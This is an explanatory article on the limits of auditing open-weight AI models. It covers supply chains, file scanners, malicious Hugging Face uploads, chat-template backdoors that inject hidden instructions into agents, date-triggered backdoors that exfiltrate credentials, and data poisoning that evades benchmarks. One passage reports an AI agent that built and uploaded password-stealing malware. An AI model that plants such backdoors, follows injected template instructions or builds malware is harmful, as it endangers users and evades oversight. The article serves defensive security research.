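# Open-weight models and the limits of auditing the released files

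## How an open-weight model travels from upload to deployment

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output. People often call such models "open source", but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them. Their developers publish the weights but may withhold the training data and code or restrict how the model is used. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

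Publishers distribute most open-weight models through Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files much as GitHub hosts code. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By 26 November 2026, it held 3,273,389 public model repositories, each a folder of files under one publisher's name. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all of them for malicious content.

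An organisation has good reason to audit an open-weight model before using it. Broadly, an audit is any examination of a model before use, from a scan of its files to tests of its behaviour. Auditing is difficult because several parties handle a model between its first upload and its final use, and each can alter what eventually runs.

### What a release contains

The released artefact is the set of files that a publisher uploads. *Emu3-Chat*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is fairly typical. It totals 34 GB and includes a configuration file of less than a kilobyte, a vocabulary, a model card and some Python code of its own. The table lists the usual parts.

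| File | Contents | What an edit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (`.safetensors`, or inside a `.gguf` file) | The trained parameters | Potentially any behaviour |
| `config.json` | The architecture, such as the number and size of layers | How software assembles the weights into a working model |
| `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary for cutting text into numbered pieces, called tokens | The input the model receives for a given text |
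| `tokenizer_config.json` | Special tokens, such as the mark for the start of a text, and the maximum input length | Where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins |
| Chat template | A small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | That text, including parts the user never sees |
| `README.md`, the model card | A description of the model | Only what downloaders believe about it |
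| Python files | Custom code for loading or running the model | Anything the code can do on the machine, if the user lets it run |

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the tokenizer files. The chat template deserves more attention than its size suggests, because the software passes every conversation through it before every reply. Models in the Safetensors format store the template in a separate text file or in the tokenizer configuration. GGUF, a format common on personal computers, packs everything into a single file. Düzgün describes its layout as a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a table of contents for the weights, and then the weights.

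An auditor can read a template or a Python file and work out what it does, but cannot do the same with a model's weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates "symbolic" artefacts, whose behaviour follows from their readable contents, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. Documentation does little to make up for this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that about 67% of the 1.86 million models studied had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. A derived model's card also tended to be shorter than its parent's.

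### Numeric formats and quantization

The numeric format sets how many bits store each weight and how those bits represent its value. Developers usually publish in BF16 or FP16. Both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16, with coarser steps between neighbouring values. "Full precision" here means the 16-bit or 32-bit format in which a model is first published.

Quantization rounds the weights to a small set of values so that each takes fewer bits to store. An 8-bit number, as in the INT8 format, can take 256 values, and a 4-bit number can take 16. For a block of weights between −0.8 and 0.7, a simple 4-bit method stores one scale, 0.1, and a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight. A weight of 0.237 becomes 2, which the software later reads back as 0.2, and the file keeps no record of the missing 0.037. Quantization methods, called quantizers, differ in their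 rounding rules, their block sizes and which weights they store with extra bits. Some first run sample text through the model, a step called calibration, to estimate which weights matter most.

People reduce the number of bits per weight to save memory. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters therefore take up 14 GB at 16 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and the running model needs more memory for the conversation in progress. A graphics card with 8 GB cannot hold the 16-bit version but can hold the 4-bit version with room to spare.

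Real files are a little larger because they also store the scales. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) describes a model for river and sediment-control standards that takes up about 15.3 GB at 16 bits and about 4.7 GB after conversion to a nominally 4-bit GGUF format. The converted file therefore uses roughly 4.9 bits per weight.

This kind of conversion has become routine as models have grown. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. They found that the average downloaded model had 17 times as many parameters in 2025 as in 2020, and that the use of quantization had risen fivefold.

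### From developer to application

The base developer of a general-purpose chat model with 7 billion parameters chooses the training data, trains the weights, adds safety training so that the model refuses harmful requests, and writes the tokenizer and chat template. The developer controls everything at this stage, and outsiders can check less of it than they once could. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

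A fine-tuner then trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal documents. The result can be a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that changes the base model's behaviour. Some publishers offer both. *Pramana* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a school of Indian logic, has one version released as an adapter that needs its base model and another with the adapter merged into the weights, together with GGUF copies. An adapter works as intended only on the exact base model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no tool in common use enforces the match.

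Fine-tuning can also weaken the base developer's safety training even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists benign fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe before. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, since organisations may reuse other people's fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training.

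The fine-tuner uploads the result to a hub such as Hugging Face. The hub's operator decides which files to scan, which repositories to remove and which models to list as trending. The publisher, however, keeps control of the repository and can replace any file in it, so one name may deliver different contents on different days. (In one malware campaign that Düzgün found, the uploader rewrote the chat templates of models that were already public.)

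A repackager then downloads the 16-bit weights, quantizes them and uploads the smaller files under another account, with no need to contact the original developer. Much of what people run comes from repackagers. Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to a single repackaging account, lmstudio-community. DeepSeek, the most downloaded developer of original models in that period, had 9.6%. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tuned models.

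Two repackagers who start from the same model seldom produce the same file. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that 61 of the 100 most popular models were each available from at least two independent publishers. It then compared different publishers' copies of the same model at the same quantization setting. In 724 of 738 such groups, or 98.1%, no two publishers had an identical file. The differences were innocent and came from the calibration data, the choice of which weights get more bits, and the order of metadata. A clean audit result for one publisher's 4-bit file therefore does not automatically extend to another's. Because mismatches are normal, a mismatch between the two files is also not evidence of tampering.

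The person who repackages a model is often a stranger to the person who made it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors of models with their safety training removed. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, which remain available when a hub takes the original down. Copies would presumably also remain available if a model were withdrawn because of a fault.

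The downloader picks one of these copies, and usually one of several files in the repository. The downloader also decides whether to run bundled Python code and whether to attach an adapter, and may quantize the model again to fit a particular machine.

Inference software, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM, then loads the weights and performs the calculations. Its developers and settings determine the numeric format of the calculations, which can differ from the format on disk. Some programs quantize weights as they load them. The software also applies the chat template, or a substitute for it, and sets defaults for how random the output is. It has a long supply chain too. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative AI system from 48 open-source projects, covering training as well as deployment, and found that it depended on 11,508 software packages.

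Finally, the application's developer adds standing instructions (the system prompt), retrieved documents, filters and perhaps tools for running commands or sending email. The team behind the river-engineering model put its system prompt in the deployment file, along with a temperature of 0.3, which makes answers less random, and a penalty on repetition. These settings affected what users saw but were not part of the 15.3 GB of merged weights.

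### What an audit covers

An audit's findings apply to the weights in the numeric format tested, with the same chat template, inference software version and adapter, if any, and to the kinds of input the auditor tried. The model's behaviour in production depends on these same factors, which may differ from those in the audit. Suppose a company tests the 16-bit weights in one program, and its teams then run the model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, in two programs, with and without an in-house adapter. The audit covered only one of those twelve configurations.

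Most conversions are done without harmful intent, and a model that behaves well in one configuration will often behave much the same in a similar one. But that is only an expectation about ordinary models, and someone still has to check each case, because rounding gives an attacker some room to make two versions of the same weights behave differently. A matching checksum shows that two files are identical, but not how they behave.

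### Four sources of harm

The most troublesome thing an audit can miss is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or some feature of the input. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for every request except those that mention a particular company. Casper and colleagues argue that long supply chains make backdoors more likely, since any actor in the chain can introduce one. The downloader's options depend heavily on which actor did so.

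A malicious publisher can plant harmful behaviour while training or fine-tuning the model. The publisher's genuine release then contains that behaviour, so the downloader has no clean original to compare it with.

When a repackager is malicious, an honest original still exists upstream. An auditor can convert that original independently and compare the result with the repackaged model, but has to compare behaviour as well as bytes because of the ordinary variation that Wang and Buyya measured. The repackager may not need to change the weights. The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found worked through their chat templates, which anyone with a text editor and a conversion tool can change.

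An impostor repository may use a known name without containing a working model. In May 2026, HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that a repository had copied the model card of an OpenAI release almost word for word and included a program that stole passwords. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. Testing the model's answers was irrelevant to detecting this fake, which users could have identified by checking which account OpenAI publishes from.

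The remaining case is an honest publisher whose training data someone else has poisoned. Developers collect text and images from sources they do not control. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how a change in such a source can enter a dataset without any notice. They cite LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. This contamination was not an attempt to alter a model, but it shows how little the users of a large dataset may know about its contents. When someone poisons the data deliberately, the publisher's name is still genuine, the files are intact, and every statement on the model card may be sincere.

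In each of these cases, the person running the model is a victim. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem, in which the user wants harmful output and looks for a model that will produce it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Auditing a model to protect its user does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the user wants a model without safeguards. The countermeasures that Casper and colleagues discuss, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or releasing a model in stages, fall mainly to the developer before publication. The two problems sometimes overlap, as in the largest campaign that Düzgün uncovered, which hid its malware in two models that the uploader offered as uncensored.

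## What file scanning can and cannot find

An audit of a downloaded model usually begins with a static scan, which examines the released files without loading or running them. The simplest scanners compare each file with a database of known malware. Those built for AI models also parse a file's structure, extract any code in it and flag code that appears harmful. Scanning every file is practical, but it helps mainly against harm that takes the form of code or readable text.

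### Weight files that contain instructions

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides weight storage formats into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based file, such as a Safetensors or GGUF file, holds numbers and labels in a fixed layout. A code-based file holds instructions that the loading software carries out to rebuild the model. The usual code-based format is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects to disk.

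Most instructions in a pickle file rebuild harmless objects such as lists. Some can import a function from a Python library on the user's machine, call that function, or alter an existing object. An attacker can use these instructions to run a system command while the file loads.

Pickle is still common despite safer alternatives. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

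A pickle scanner identifies the functions that a file would import and checks them against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions, so it can miss any that are not on the list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, permits only functions on an allowlist of safe ones. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), this blocks every known pickle attack. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list.

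Both kinds can go wrong because the same function can serve good and bad purposes. Models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, use a standard Python function to look up parts of the model by name. Attackers can use that function too, and all three scanners flagged harmless YOLO models because of it. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, therefore traces what a file would do with each suspicious function, without executing it, and gives the trace to a language model to judge. They compared the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files.

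| Scanner | Basis of the verdict | Files scanned successfully | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Traced use of each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could process. There were seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could process, and the table does not count these as misses. Anyone using a scanner should therefore reject any file it cannot process, or at least inspect that file by hand.

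False alarms matter a great deal when malware is rare. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms for each real one, and DITTO about 70. PickleScan may do better on ordinary files, since Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the benign files in the test. Still, Hugging Face's labels show a similar problem. Of 8,859 popular pickle files with a result, the site marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand and found them all benign.

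Results also vary with the test set. In *PickleBall* (2025), ModelScan raised no false alarms but missed nine malicious models, while another tool, ModelTracer, missed 40 of 84. DITTO's accuracy also depends on its language model. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default, though most of those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others, but that is fast enough for an organisation that vets a few models a week.

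### What Safetensors removes and what it leaves

The Safetensors format avoids the pickle problem by leaving no place for instructions. A short header lists the position and numeric format of each of the model's tensors, which are blocks of numbers. The numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. As Düzgün points out, the loader also rejects any file in which the declared tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, so nobody can append a program to the end.

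A user who needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which runs only instructions on an approved list. PyTorch, the library behind most pickle-based models, has used one by default since version 2.6. But restricted loaders also reject some legitimate models. According to Qin and colleagues, the one tested in *PickleBall* failed to load 51 of 252 benign models.

Safetensors protects only the weight file. A bug in the loading software can let an attacker run code through another file, even the configuration file. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed such a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. A doctored configuration file could run an attacker's code during a routine load, even when the user had forbidden custom code (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0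 through 5.2.x (SecurityBrief Asia, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the loading software the organisation runs, as well as which files it downloaded.

Safetensors also does not restrict the values of the weights. If a publisher trains a model to behave badly, the format will store its weights as accurately as any other model's.

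### What Hugging Face scans by default

Hugging Face runs several scanners on public files and shows the results beside each file. One is the antivirus scanner ClamAV, which checks every file each time the publisher changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco has extended ClamAV to detect risky instructions in common pickle-based files. The site also displays the imports in each pickle file, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes.

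Commercial scanners add further checks. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle files, files from the Keras library and some other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the product. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file to check for malicious use, because code in weight files "is not always malicious", as Hugging Face puts it. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), which pools many antivirus engines.

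A file with no warning may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The file stayed on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. When it was found, every scanner either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. The file was only 10.2 KB, far too small to contain a language model, so its listed size would have been enough to raise suspicion.

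Warnings are imperfect evidence of whether a model is malicious. JFrog notes in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones are unmarked.

### Code that comes with the model

Publishers of models with new architectures often include Python files, because the standard software cannot yet assemble these models. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, and they then have the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern for Hugging Face and similar hubs such as ModelScope and OpenCSG.

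Custom code is harder to scan than a pickle file. A pickle file has a narrow purpose, so a call to a networking function stands out. But a Python program may need to download something or read a file, so a scanner that flagged every such action would flag much legitimate code.

A campaign in autumn 2026 exploited this weakness. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. They were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known Chinese model, and targeted people who run servers with graphics cards. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and no model. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and neither detected what the Python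 code did.

Pluto Security found the first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The download figure probably overstates the damage, since one server can download a model many times and many downloaders never run it. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker made about $5,000.

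ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a similar attack, which JFrog uncovered on 24 November 2026. A new account published a fake fine-tuned Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded them. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested it. Much of JFrog's evidence came from the agent's test run, which mistakenly sent the agent's own secrets, including an API key and a database password, to a repository on Hugging Face fourteen seconds after the upload.

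The fake Llama carried the same malicious code in its Python files and in two pickle files. Five hours later, the account published a second fake with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to inspect. Hugging Face showed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Both campaigns depended on users allowing custom code to run. Keeping custom code disabled is the safest policy, but it rules out some legitimate models. If an organisation needs one of those models, ThreatRoundup advises reading the Python files first and then pinning the exact version reviewed, so that the publisher cannot replace the code later. An automated scanner can show a reviewer where to start, but it is a poor substitute for reading the files.

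### Chat templates and leftover data

A chat template is also a small program, but an attacker can use it to influence the model without attacking the computer. The template can add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees, and the model follows them as though they came from the application's developer. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that added such instructions only when a chosen phrase appeared. Across eighteen models, the phrase cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. The weights were the same in both conditions, and without the phrase the models performed as well as before.

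Fogel and colleagues then uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, later removing them, and the scanners flagged none of them. The researchers attribute this to the design of the scanners, which look for malware, unsafe loading instructions and software vulnerabilities. A template that inserts a sentence contains none of these. Running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks access to the rest of the machine, stops them from running system commands, which the fake Llama's template also attempted. It does not stop them from inserting text, because that is a template's normal function.

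Templates are short and readable, so an auditor can extract the template from a repackaged file and compare it line by line with the original developer's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They caution that many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own standing instructions, so a difference calls for a closer look but doesn't prove tampering. They also propose automatic rules to flag suspicious combinations of features. These rules would have caught the team's own test files, but a careful attacker could get round them.

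Reviewing templates across a whole hub seems feasible. In April 2026, Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A hub could review each template once and then only new ones. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally, neither committed to a fix.

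Another weak point of GGUF files is that they can carry extra data after the last tensor. The header declares where every tensor begins and ends, and the inference software reads only those parts, so the extra data has no effect on the model and triggers no warning. A scanner can detect it by calculating where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the file size.

### The scan of November 2026

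On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face, including 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them. Düzgün also released a tool that checks a GGUF file for suspicious templates and for data after the last tensor.

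The five malicious models that the scan found came from two accounts and amount to about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. Together they had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Faisal cites a count of 2,807 a day later. Two of the models contained a Windows program, stored after the last tensor, for spying on and controlling a computer. Their templates made the model begin each reply with a command that, if the user ran it, would start the program. The other three targeted AI agents that had permission to run commands. Their templates contained instructions to download and run a script. Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself.

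Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on these files, although a tool that looked in the right places could have found clear signs. In the first two models, the hidden program was present from the start, but the account added the harmful template days later. A template check at upload would have passed both models, while a check for leftover data would have caught them immediately. This is a good reason to run both checks and repeat them whenever a file changes.

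Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but this did not remove the copies people already had. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available on 29 November in Ollama's own model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it because its checksum matched that of the known malicious file.

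The scan's count of five may leave out other malicious models in circulation. The scan could not include private repositories, models on other hubs or repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as those of the fake Llama campaign two days earlier. Its rules could also have missed a harmful template. Because the scan examined only templates and file layouts, it could not have detected a model trained to misbehave.

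### Why learned behaviour has no signature

Malware scanners work because malicious code has recognisable features. Copies of a program share sequences of bytes, and even a new program has to call certain functions to steal a password or open a network connection. A behaviour trained into a model has no such features. For example, training a backdoor into a coding assistant slightly changes a great many weights. Each weight is still an ordinary number, and the same weights also help the model write good code when the backdoor isn't triggered.

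A database of known bad weights would not solve the problem, because planting the same behaviour in another model, or repeating the training with different examples, would produce different weights. A checksum can identify an exact copy of a model already known to be harmful, as in the Ollama case, but quantizing the model changes the checksum and may leave the behaviour intact. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base helps little more, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights. Some researchers have built tools that look for statistical traces of backdoors in a model's weights or internal activity, but these work quite differently from a file scanner.

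DITTO's perfect detection rate comes from a test on malicious files that ran commands, opened network connections, altered files or stole data when loaded. The test did not check whether the scanner could detect harmful behaviour that a model had learned, which is outside the scanner's purpose.

Scanning is well worth doing for that purpose. The attacks that investigators found on Hugging Face in 2026 relied mostly on code in pickle or Python files, altered templates, or programs stored beside the weights. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports, for instance, that the fake OpenAI release used a Python loader script. Existing scanners missed several of these attacks, but an auditor could have found all of them by examining the files. An organisation that accepts only Safetensors and GGUF files, refuses custom code, checks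 templates and looks for leftover data would have avoided nearly all of them.

Attackers have good reason to prefer code, since it gives them immediate control of a machine and requires no model training. Another reason investigators find mostly code is that their tools scan for it. A backdoor in the weights would have passed all of these scans, so the lack of such backdoors among the known attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare.

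## Why benchmarks and red-teaming miss conditional behaviour

A file scan cannot reveal what a model has learned, so an auditor also has to run the model and examine its output. Benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or other AI models search for inputs that produce harmful output. Both methods are good at finding faults that appear across many inputs, but much worse at finding conditional behaviour, which appears only in particular circumstances, such as when a backdoor's trigger is present.

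### What a behavioural test estimates

A behavioural test estimates how often a model fails on the kinds of input tried, under the settings used. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The rule of three approximates this calculation for any large number of trials, giving a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

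A failure rate of 0.1% can still be serious, since it means 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The bound also leaves out what the auditor knows from other sources, such as who published the model. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, favour combining the test results with such information, and warn that using the bound out of caution may backfire.

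More fundamentally, the 0.1% bound applies only to the distribution from which the prompts came. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever a prompt names a certain company, and one prompt in a million does so. The overall failure rate is then 0.0001%, well within the bound, and there is only a 0.3% chance that any of the 3,000 prompts names the company. If the trigger is a future date and the auditor runs every test under today's date, no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

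Even a single prompt needs repeated trials, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 313 harmful requests without a safety prompt. The model failed at least once on 36 requests when each was tried five times, and on 57 when each was tried 25 times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B led to a different verdict from the majority of 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts.

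Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability, however small, that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it cannot forecast the effect of a trigger that the test leaves out.

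### An agent that waited for a date

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this kind to see which methods would detect it. They used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters as agents that issue tool calls, which are commands for other software to carry out. The trigger was the date in the system prompt. If the year was before 2026, the agent only did the requested work, but if it was 2026, the agent also issued a command to send the user's credentials to an outside server.

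The researchers made three poisoned versions at each size and gave each version 1,000 requests dated 2026 and 1,000 with earlier dates. The poisoned versions made the malicious call on at least 99.6% of the requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a clean model on the same conversations without the poisoned examples. The table gives results for the 8B models, using the simplest of the three poisoned versions.

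| Measure | Base model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 benchmarks | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest (refusing the right requests) | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Malicious calls, earlier date | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Malicious calls, date in 2026 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

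On the 18-benchmark average, all three poisoned 8B versions scored between 0.1 points below the base model and 0.6 points above it. The poisoned 4B versions scored about six points below their base model, but the clean 4B fine-tune scored seven points below it. An auditor who noticed the drop would reasonably have attributed it to ordinary fine-tuning.

The four alignment benchmarks in the table did not separate poisoned models from clean ones either. The drop in TruthfulQA scores came from fine-tuning, and the poisoned model did better than the clean one on XSTest. BBQ showed a 7.7-point gap, but at only one model size. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean model per size, so they could not rule out chance variation. Someone who downloads a suspect model usually has no matching clean version to compare it with.

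Benchmarks miss the backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the poisoned model behaves normally unless the trigger is present. Even a benchmark with some triggered tasks might show little change. In 95–97% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the agent also made the correct tool call, so a scorer that checked only for that call would have marked the task successful.

At temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, the poisoned agents never mentioned the upload to the user. The base model mentioned it in over 90% of its responses when the researchers placed the same call and its result in the conversation. A red team would therefore have needed to log the tool calls, because one that read only the replies could have tested the agent in the right year and still found nothing wrong.

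With such a log, even untriggered testing had some chance of success. A false-fire rate of 0.6% would produce about 18 malicious calls in 3,000 requests. But one of the 4B versions produced none in 1,000. All of these requests closely resembled the ones in the training data, and an auditor using different ones might have seen fewer malicious calls.

### Poisoned data and honest publishers

The publisher in the SilentCall scenario is malicious, but poisoned training data can also put a backdoor in an honest publisher's model. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage.

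Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13B models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

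Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still mostly refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar but different phrase. Red-teamers often work by refining a prompt that has partly succeeded, but a prompt that nearly matches the trigger may give no sign that they are close.

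Souly and colleagues studied a simple behaviour, gibberish, and did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more harmful behaviour, running a program from an attacker's server. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on web text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data.

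The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, the 4B model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and their benchmark scores were close to those of unpoisoned models.

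This attack needed much more poisoned text than the gibberish backdoor. The 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the 4B model issued the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts in a single training run. The 250-document threshold therefore does not apply to every kind of backdoor.

An outsider may well be able to get text into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that placing 250 documents would require attempts on 100,000 to one million web pages, which automation makes feasible.

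An honest publisher's benchmarks and red-teaming can miss conditional behaviour just as a downloader's can, and nobody on its staff knows the trigger. A good reputation is strong evidence that the publisher means no harm, but weaker evidence that its training data contained nothing harmful. These experiments show that such an attack is possible, but not that it has happened to any model in general use.

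### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing cannot find every backdoor. The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

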